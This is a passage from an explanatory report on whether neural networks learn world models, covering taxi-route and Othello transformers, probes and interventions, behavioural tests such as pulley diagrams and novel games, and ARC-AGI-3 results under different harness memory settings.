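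The signal was weakest late in a ride when the destination was still far away. Such states made up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides like the ones the network trained on, because those rides typically began about nine moves from the destination. In the rides used to draw the map, the typical distance was 32 moves. When Beckmann and colleagues generated rides of this kind, late and distant states made up 5.4% of the total and accounted for 57% of the rides that left the streets. The earlier control by Vafa and colleagues was misleading because it ruled out slips scattered at random, while these slips were concentrated in conditions that were rare in training.

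The same problem affected the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test, the network's activity showed the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, during the continuations. To confirm this, the researchers kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination.

| Moves left to the destination | Compression score | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
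|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

A faulty map of the starting intersection could not explain this pattern, because the two routes and the place where they met were the same in every row.

Finally, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position after every move. The share of rides that stayed on legal streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains show that the network's map was usable when it had a clear signal of where the taxi was. But the researchers supplied that signal themselves, and more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so the signal alone was not enough.

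Vafa and colleagues were still right that the network is fragile, and it hasn't recovered the world model by their definition, which requires it to allow exactly the legal sequences. But they were wrong to infer a jumbled internal map from jumbled routes. Millière and Rathkopf warn against this kind of inference in their account of anthropocentric bias, though the cause here was a gap in the network's training rather than badly worded instructions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't support the inference either, because it derives a model from an agent's broad success and doesn't explain why an agent fails. In this report's terms, the network had a fairly deep model of Manhattan's streets but used it unreliably.

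### Two networks with poor maps

The same methods gave a very different result for the other two taxi networks.

| Training routes | Intersections decoded | Next intersection predicted | Legal rides | Detours completed | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Noisy shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |

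Here faulty behaviour went with a faulty map. A reader could have picked out the network with the good map from the last three columns alone. The behavioural tests were less useful for ranking the other two networks, since the one with more decodable intersections had the lower compression score.

The figures of 12.7% and 17.1% need careful interpretation because they count only intersections that one particular readout got right at least 90% of the time. In the network trained on shortest routes, a trained probe read the taxi's position with 92.3% accuracy, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues had found. But edits based on that probe redirected the taxi in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for edits based on average patterns. A probe can therefore find position information in a form that has little influence on the network's moves. The low scores for predicting the next intersection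 are further evidence that these two networks lack a good street map.

They did have a goal compass, and it steered the taxi almost as accurately as the one in the network trained on random walks. This makes sense if a network learns what its training rewards, as Yildirim and Paul argue. A network that only sees direct routes can predict most moves from the direction of the destination, and gets little practice with streets that lead away from it. The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, since the network trained on noisy shortest routes was the same size as the one trained on random walks and processed more tokens.

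Behavioural scores can also differ between networks whose maps are about equally good. A smaller network trained on random walks completed 77.5% of its detours and a larger one 63.1%, though nearly all intersections were decodable in both. The smaller network had trained for longer and lost track of the taxi about a third as often. Very early in its training, a network of this kind scored 0.404 for compression although only 1.8% of its rides were legal. Two routes can pass the compression test because the network allows the same wrong continuations after both.

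A developer who sees a network make many illegal turns would want to know which problem it has. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training the random-walk network on additional long rides to distant destinations. More such rides might not help a network that has never learned the streets if they all still follow the shortest route.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues returned to the question in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which introduces the *inductive bias probe*, a behavioural test of how a network learns. The name is confusing because "probe" often means a classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way instead of another.

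In the four-room house, such a test might give each room a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers would briefly train the network on a few routes, each labelled by the room where it ends, and ask it to label other routes. They would repeat this with many labellings. A network that learns by room should give all routes to the hall the same label each time, but should not consistently treat the hall and the bedroom alike across labellings.

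The main experiment concerns planets. Vafa and his co-authors trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions over time. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further to give the force on each planet. According to Newton, the size of that force is

*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network's forces were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

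This is good evidence that the network had not learned to organise orbits by the quantities in Newton's laws, but weaker evidence that it had no world model of orbits at all. The simulated planets don't pull on one another, so each follows a regular path around its sun. Johannes Kepler predicted such paths from their geometry decades before Newton explained them with gravity. The network could have done something similar, which would be a shallow model, like the orrery.

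On Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored no better on this test than one with no Othello training. This result is compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. A network can use the board to choose moves without relying on it when learning something else, especially if a simpler feature of its activity fits the few examples as well. The researchers found a candidate for that feature, the set of legal next moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, its boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the right ones. On new tasks, too, the networks tended to treat positions alike if they had the same legal moves.

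Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency to group places by legal moves in a network with a good map. The taxi network gives similar patterns to intersections with the same exits, but the patterns still differ enough to identify nearly every intersection. This grouping therefore doesn't show that a network can't tell places apart. Early in training, the network learned which moves were legal before it could reliably distinguish individual intersections, so the grouping may be a stage on the way to a finer map.

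### From street maps to ordinary text

The taxi network meets two conditions that the philosopher Nicholas Shea set for one kind of representation. The structure of the internal states must correspond to the structure of the thing represented, and the system must exploit that correspondence to perform its task. The readouts of intersections and streets are evidence that the structures correspond, and the edits that redirected the taxi are evidence that the network exploits the correspondence.

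Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains why correspondence alone is not enough. Correspondences are very common. For example, three coat hooks in a row have the same order as the kitchen, the hall and the bedroom, but nobody uses the hooks to find their way around the house. Place cells, by contrast, are neurons in a rat's brain that become active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places have strong links, and in some models of route planning, the brain uses those links to find a short path when the rat is not moving. If these models are right, the rat's success depends on how well the links match the layout of its surroundings.

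Some activity inside language models clearly corresponds to things in the world. Williams describes how Gurnee and Tegmark used a linear probe to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a language model's activity. Some of that activity was arranged like a timeline, with the activity for each event falling between that for earlier and later ones. Abdou and colleagues also found a weaker correspondence between colour words and colours.

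Williams offers two rival explanations for such findings. The match might be a coincidence that plays no part in what the model does, or the model might be using some other structure that happens to resemble the world, such as how often place names occur together. Pairs such as London and New York could help distinguish that structure from geography, since writers often mention them together although they are far apart. A researcher could change the location that a model's activity encodes for one of the cities and see whether the model's answers about distances, time zones and routes all change to fit.

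A further difficulty is that many language models take in and produce only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually replies convincingly to a message about coconuts. But it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the word to one. Exploitation has to explain success at some task, and if a model's only task is to produce suitable text, it is not obvious that the task involves coconuts. The taxi network avoids part of this difficulty because its tokens are moves, and an illegal move is a mistake about the streets. Williams nevertheless argues that text-only models might represent the real world, and that whether they do is an empirical question.

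Vafa and colleagues ran their compression test on eight large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" gives the same arrangement as "Bob is in seat 2 and Cal is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 for compression, and the best model scored 0.53. These models are now old. The taxi reanalysis also makes the meaning of the scores unclear, because a model could have represented the seating correctly and gone wrong when it judged the next statement. Outsiders can't check this for GPT-4 because its weights are private.

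Other evidence suggests language models sometimes fail in that way. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, who found that models can form a representation from information in a prompt and still fail to use it when a task requires it.

One group has tried to improve both street maps and language models by changing how they train. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, start from the fact that a transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it has little incentive to keep a compact summary of the current state. They add a second task to next-token prediction. A small helper network must predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token:

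*hₙ₊₁ ≈ p(hₙ, xₙ₊₁)*

Here *hₙ* is the internal state after *n* tokens, *xₙ₊₁* is the next token and *p* is the helper. This rewards the transformer for having a consistent rule for getting from one state to the next, much like *t* in the homomorphism condition. Van der Pol and colleagues warned that a network can satisfy such a rule trivially by making all its states the same, but the transformer must also predict the next token, which it couldn't do well if every state were identical.

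On the taxi routes, the method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under random detours from 85% to 95%. Beckmann and colleagues remeasured the released networks and found a smaller difference in compression, 0.556 against 0.523. But their probes predicted the next intersection correctly 94.8% of the time in the network with the extra task and 81.9% in the one without it. The method therefore seems to have improved the part of the map it targeted.

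Teoh and colleagues also trained language models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best version of their method raised average accuracy on eight language tests from 58.82% to 59.21%, but did worse than ordinary training on some of them. They suggest that larger models may be needed for a bigger gain.

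## Whether these standards predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations

A firm that wants a language model to answer customers or plan deliveries can't test the model on every request it will get. Well-organised concepts, skill at new combinations and an accurate internal map matter to this firm only if they help it predict where the model will go wrong better than it could from the benchmark scores that developers already publish.

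The firm needs tests with predictive validity, meaning that their scores forecast behaviour outside the test. These tests need not have construct validity, which means measuring the ability they are named after. A vocabulary quiz might forecast fairly well which new employees will pick up the accounting software, even though it doesn't test their use of that software. A good test of mental rotation does measure mental rotation, but it may not help in choosing people to answer the phone.

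Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity because they predict real-world performance badly. That may be true of many of them, but a benchmark could also measure the ability it targets accurately and still predict badly because the job also requires other abilities. A system might really be good at olympiad problems and still lack the adaptability a working mathematician needs.

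### Holding general ability fixed

Researchers could test whether a criterion predicts failures by scoring many models on it and then recording their error rates on tasks written after the models were finished. A correlation alone wouldn't be enough, because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. The researchers would have to compare models of equal general ability or adjust for ability statistically.

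The usual adjustment is a *partial correlation*. Let *x* be the correlation between the criterion and success on the new tasks, *y* the correlation between an ordinary benchmark and success on the new tasks, and *z* the correlation between the criterion and the benchmark. With the benchmark score held fixed, the criterion's correlation with success is

*(x − yz) / √((1 − y²)(1 − z²))*

| Invented criterion | *x* | *y* | *z* | With the benchmark held fixed |
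|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largely repeats the benchmark | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Measures something else as well | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Each criterion alone predicts success slightly less well than the benchmark. But someone who already knows the benchmark score would learn much more from the criterion in the second row than from the other.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose a version of this test for AI agents. They would score each agent on five criteria, partly drawn from cognitive science, such as whether it keeps track of facts over a long session and whether it changes its approach after a failure. To measure how an agent responds to failure, a tester could insert errors into the results it gets from its tools, then see whether it revises its plan or repeats the same call. Upreti and colleagues predict that agents with the same overall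 success rate will score differently on the five criteria, and that these differences will forecast different failures in use. They leave the data collection to future work.

The taxi networks are a small example of such data. The quality of their maps predicted which of them could handle detours, while their nearly perfect rates of legal moves did not. But three networks are too few to estimate a correlation, and they had also trained on different routes.

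### Familiar problems with new answers

An easier way to look for future failures is to alter a problem that a model already solves. In one famous letter-string problem, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the task is to change *pqrs* in the same way. Most people answer *pqrt*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 researchers reported that GPT-3 did better than people on several sets of analogy problems, including letter-string problems, and nearly as well on another.

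Martha Lewis and Mitchell then specified new alphabets, some with a few letters reordered and others with letters replaced by symbols such as % and &. Suppose an alphabet swaps *b* and *t*, so that *b* follows *s*. The answer is now *pqrb*, but a system that has only learned the usual solutions to such puzzles will still write *pqrt*. People did about as well with the new alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell found the same pattern in most cases when they altered digit puzzles and story analogies.

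GPT-3's original scores therefore poorly predicted how it would do with a new alphabet. It is less clear what the failures predict. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who attributed the failures to difficulty with counting, reported that GPT-4 could solve altered puzzles when it could write and run code. If they are right, the test predicted trouble with tasks that involve counting without tools better than it predicted trouble with analogies. The models in this dispute are also long out of date.

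A test using pulleys involves more physics. Psychologists have used pulleys for decades to study how people imagine machines working. A pulley system's *mechanical advantage* is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but must pull twice as much rope. Extra pulleys don't always help, since some only change the direction of the pull.

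In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave language models TikZ code for drawing pulley systems, without the drawings themselves. In the first study, they asked four models to work out each system's mechanical advantage, which was always a whole number from 1 to 5. They made 810 diagrams by varying the arrangement, adding pulleys that only redirected the rope, and changing irrelevant features such as the height of the ceiling. Each model received the code for every diagram five times.

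In the second study, the models had to choose between a working system and one with the same parts placed at random. The third used a subtler fake, in which the parts looked properly connected but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. Only two of the models were still available for this study.

| Task | Trials per model | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the mechanical advantage | 4,050 | 20% | 23.1% to 26.1% |
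| Working system or jumbled parts | 150 | 50% | 71.3% to 92.0% |
| Working system or connected fake | 300 | 50% | 46.3% and 55.3% |

Always answering "3" in the first study would have scored 20%, and even the best model, GPT-4o, did only slightly better. The models' estimates tended to rise with the true value, but for three of the four models this relationship disappeared or turned slightly negative once Robertson and Wolff controlled for the number of pulleys and other features. The models seem to have counted pulleys, a reasonable rule of thumb because systems with more pulleys often have a greater mechanical advantage. They also mostly ignored the distractors and the height of the ceiling.

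GPT-4o's score of 55.3% in the last study looks marginally better than chance, so Robertson and Wolff checked whether it reflected understanding. If GPT-4o had understood some of the 30 pairs, it should have got those right whether the working system was on the left or the right. Its scores on the two versions had a slightly negative, statistically insignificant correlation, which suggests it was guessing.

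The studies also show that a model's success on one task can be a poor guide to its performance on another, even within a narrow subject. GPT-4o was the best of the four models at estimating mechanical advantage but the worst at spotting jumbled parts. Claude 3 Opus was the best at spotting them but did no better than chance with the connected fakes. A tester who stopped after the second study might have concluded that Claude could tell a working machine from a broken one.

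Robertson and Wolff report no human scores for the same task. Most people would probably struggle to follow a rope through lines of drawing code, so the models' failures could come partly from the format. A tester could check this by replacing the code with a plain list of what is attached to what. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the study is more useful as an example of good test design than as evidence about current systems.

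### A game that nobody has seen

Altered puzzles still begin with something familiar. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose testing how quickly a system can build a model of a game it has never seen. They call this *world model induction*, and they think most tests miss it because those tests examine what a system learned in training rather than how it learns from a few attempts in an unfamiliar environment.

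Their theory of how people do it has several levels. At the bottom is an *instance world model*, Ω₁, which describes one particular environment, such as the streets of New York. Above it are more abstract models, Ω₂, Ω₃ and so on, which hold knowledge that carries over to other environments, such as how solid objects behave. After an observation *e*, the learner updates its beliefs about the whole stack, Ω, as follows:

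*P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) … P(Ωₙ | Ωₙ₊₁)*

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability of the observation if the instance model were correct. Each of the other terms is the probability of a model given the more abstract one above it. This is Bayes' rule with the prior split into levels.

One game that Ying and colleagues describe has grey blocks and a balloon, and the player has to discover that adding a block lowers the balloon. Suppose a player is considering only two rules. Under one, each added block lowers the balloon. Under the other, the blocks do nothing and the balloon moves up or down at random. Someone who knows that loads weigh things down might give the first rule a probability of 0.8. When they add a block and the balloon sinks, that probability rises to

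*(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89*

A player without that general knowledge might start at 0.1. The same observation would raise this only to 0.18, and the player would have to see the balloon sink seven times in a row to pass 0.89. On this theory, people learn new games quickly because their abstract models already rule out most of the possibilities.

Players can also learn faster by choosing informative actions. Adding a block just to see what happens may not bring a player closer to winning, but it helps them distinguish between the two rules. Ying and colleagues compare this to the way children experiment.

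A game can test this ability only if its important rules are hidden, so that the player must explore to find them. It also has to differ enough from chess, Go and well-known video games that a system can't reuse an existing model or recall an online guide. Changing the colours or the starting position isn't enough. Ying and colleagues want later levels to introduce new objects or change the rules. They also want some sets of games to share a deeper principle, such as gravity, so that testers can see whether learning one game helps with the next. Some games should involve other players with their own goals. The researchers recommend a process that keeps generating new games, because any game stops being new once systems have practised it.

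They also require that ordinary people find the games intuitive and easy to learn. This lets researchers compare people with machines, but it brings back the objection about human yardsticks. Games chosen because people learn them easily favour systems that share human expectations. This bias is reasonable for predicting how a system will cope in offices and kitchens that people designed, but a system might do badly on such games and still learn quickly about protein folding.

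Ying and colleagues mainly propose measuring *sample efficiency*, which is how well a system plays after a fixed number of attempts, or how many attempts it needs to match an average person. They would also look at how the system explores. In work by Tsividis and colleagues, people went straight to the parts of the screen where they could learn something about the rules. A program that built explicit theories of the game was also fairly systematic, while a network trained by rewards wandered widely. Finally, Ying and colleagues would inspect the system's model directly by reading any code it writes, probing its internal activity, or asking it questions about the game.

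Sample efficiency alone can't show which term of the formula explains a system's success. A language model might learn the balloon game in one move because it reasons well from evidence, or because its training text already made that rule seem likely. A game in which loaded balloons rise would help distinguish the two, since the familiar assumption would slow the model down. Ying and colleagues note that people adapt quite well to worlds that break the ordinary laws of physics.

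AutumnBench, the test that includes the balloon game, measures learning separately from playing well. A system first explores a small grid world with no goal and no rewards. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, spot when something breaks the rules, and make a plan. A system that failed at planning could still spot the broken rule, which would show that it had learned how that world works. AutumnBench follows a 2025 protocol called WorldTest. People did better than the frontier models in the original comparison, but those models are now old.

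### From under 1% to 100%

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It has 135 small games without instructions. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can choose from a few actions, but has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

The Decoder reported that, at launch, people had solved every game, while the best AI model scored 0.37%. AI scores were so low partly because of the scoring method, which compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline and squares the ratio. A system that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns a quarter of the credit. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

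The human baseline is also easy to misread. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People could solve 100% of the games only in the sense that at least one person solved each game. OpenAI estimated in July that the average tester would have scored 48%. The baseline was originally the second-best player's performance on each level, but a single lucky run could distort it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline is now the median player's performance. This is easier to match, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

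The change is far too small to explain the rise in scores that followed. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%.

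The notes GPT-6 Astra kept during play look very much like world models. It recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions it planned to take, in a compact notation it invented for each game. One entry gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, added rules for moving guards, and checked its predictions against the screen. A rule that maps one game state to the next, and that the system corrects when it fails, plays the role of *t* in the homomorphism condition.

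These notes are better evidence than a fluent explanation of the rules would be, because the model used them to choose its moves. They don't show what happens inside the network, and some of the world model may exist only in the notes. This matters little to a buyer as long as the system can always keep notes.

### Lost memory or missing ability

Language models may have scored as they did in March 2026 because they could not build models of new worlds, or because the test handicapped them. Later results partly support both explanations, but for different models.

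OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July, scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders describe two problems with the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

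Bigio and Sanders ran the same model on the same public games, but kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize now reports scores from its standard harness, in which a model chooses what to write down for later, alongside scores with each developer's own memory settings. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory settings |
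|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The weights are the same across each row, so for the three newer models most of the gap came from lost memory. With its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". It would have been a mistake to conclude from a score of 62.7% that it couldn't work out the other games.

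ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage with its own notes rather than retained reasoning, and a common harness makes it easier to compare developers. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that harness with 81.2%. But the human testers could remember their reasoning from move to move, so the scores with memory are the better comparison with people. The standard scores are more useful to someone who plans to run a model in software that discards its reasoning.

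Memory doesn't explain everything, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% even with its reasoning kept, well below GPT-6 Astra's score two months later. Results by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, suggest it was missing a systematic method. Their harness makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and plan inside it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran at a higher effort setting any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, a model that could not represent the rules at all would be very unlikely to come close.

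So GPT-5.6 Sol could express and test a good model of a game, but did not reliably do so unless the harness made it. The harness supplied the scientific method, which is a large part of what Ying and colleagues want to measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. That rule is right for judging a model alone, but when a finished product is being judged, the harness is part of what the customer gets.

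Smaller systems can benefit from the same approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a compressed open model that ran on one graphics card without internet access. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its weights did not change in response to the test games, so anything it learned about a game was in its context or its files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so the files alone don't explain the score.

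Format and perception could still hold back some models. In ARC-AGI-3 a model may receive each scene as a long array of symbols, while people see coloured shapes. On the older ConceptARC puzzles, models did far worse with images than with text. A fair test would vary one thing at a time:

| Suspected problem | Change to the test | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses its reasoning | Keep it between moves | The score rises |
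| It can't make out the scene | Supply a list of objects and positions | The score rises |
| It can't discover the rules | Supply the rules | The score rises, and without them it predicts untried actions badly |
| It can't plan | Supply the rules | The score stays low, though its predictions are good |

It would also help to give people the scenes as rows of digits. If they too did much worse, the format would explain part of the original gap. Researchers can also read the replays. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, then used AI tools to find where the models' reasoning departed from it.

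### From puzzles to games, and from games to work

ARC Prize publishes scores for the same models on ARC-AGI-2, the older grid puzzles, which require no exploration. These scores allow a rough check of how well an ordinary puzzle score predicts success in unfamiliar games. Here are some entries from ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to 20 November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
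| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Nineteen entries have scores on both the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the ARC-AGI-3 games. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order on both tests. ARC-AGI-2 scores therefore predict fairly well which models will do better on ARC-AGI-3. They are much less useful for predicting a particular model's score, since models within a few points of each other on ARC-AGI-2 range from 7.8% to 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

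The published scores mix different memory settings, which accounts for some of that range. Gemini 4 Argon's 97.5% is its score with memory, while GPT-5.6's 7.8% is from the harness that deleted its reasoning. Including very weak and very strong models also raises the correlation. Even so, 0.89 is high, and a new measure of conceptual structure or compositional skill would have to explain differences that an easy-to-run puzzle test doesn't, such as why Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so much better in the games than Inkling 2 Small.

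ARC-AGI-3 also needs scrutiny as a predictor of performance at work. Its games are small, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world and does not regard GPT-6 Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. A delivery planner has to deal with drivers who fall ill, customers who change their minds and goals that nobody has stated precisely. Upreti and colleagues cite a trip-planning benchmark that has some of these complications. A task can involve up to 15 user messages and more than 150 tool calls. The agents tested on it completed at most half of the easier tasks and fewer than a tenth of the hardest ones. Testing the models of late 2026 on such tasks would show whether those that learn new games fastest make fewer mistakes than others with the same puzzle scores.
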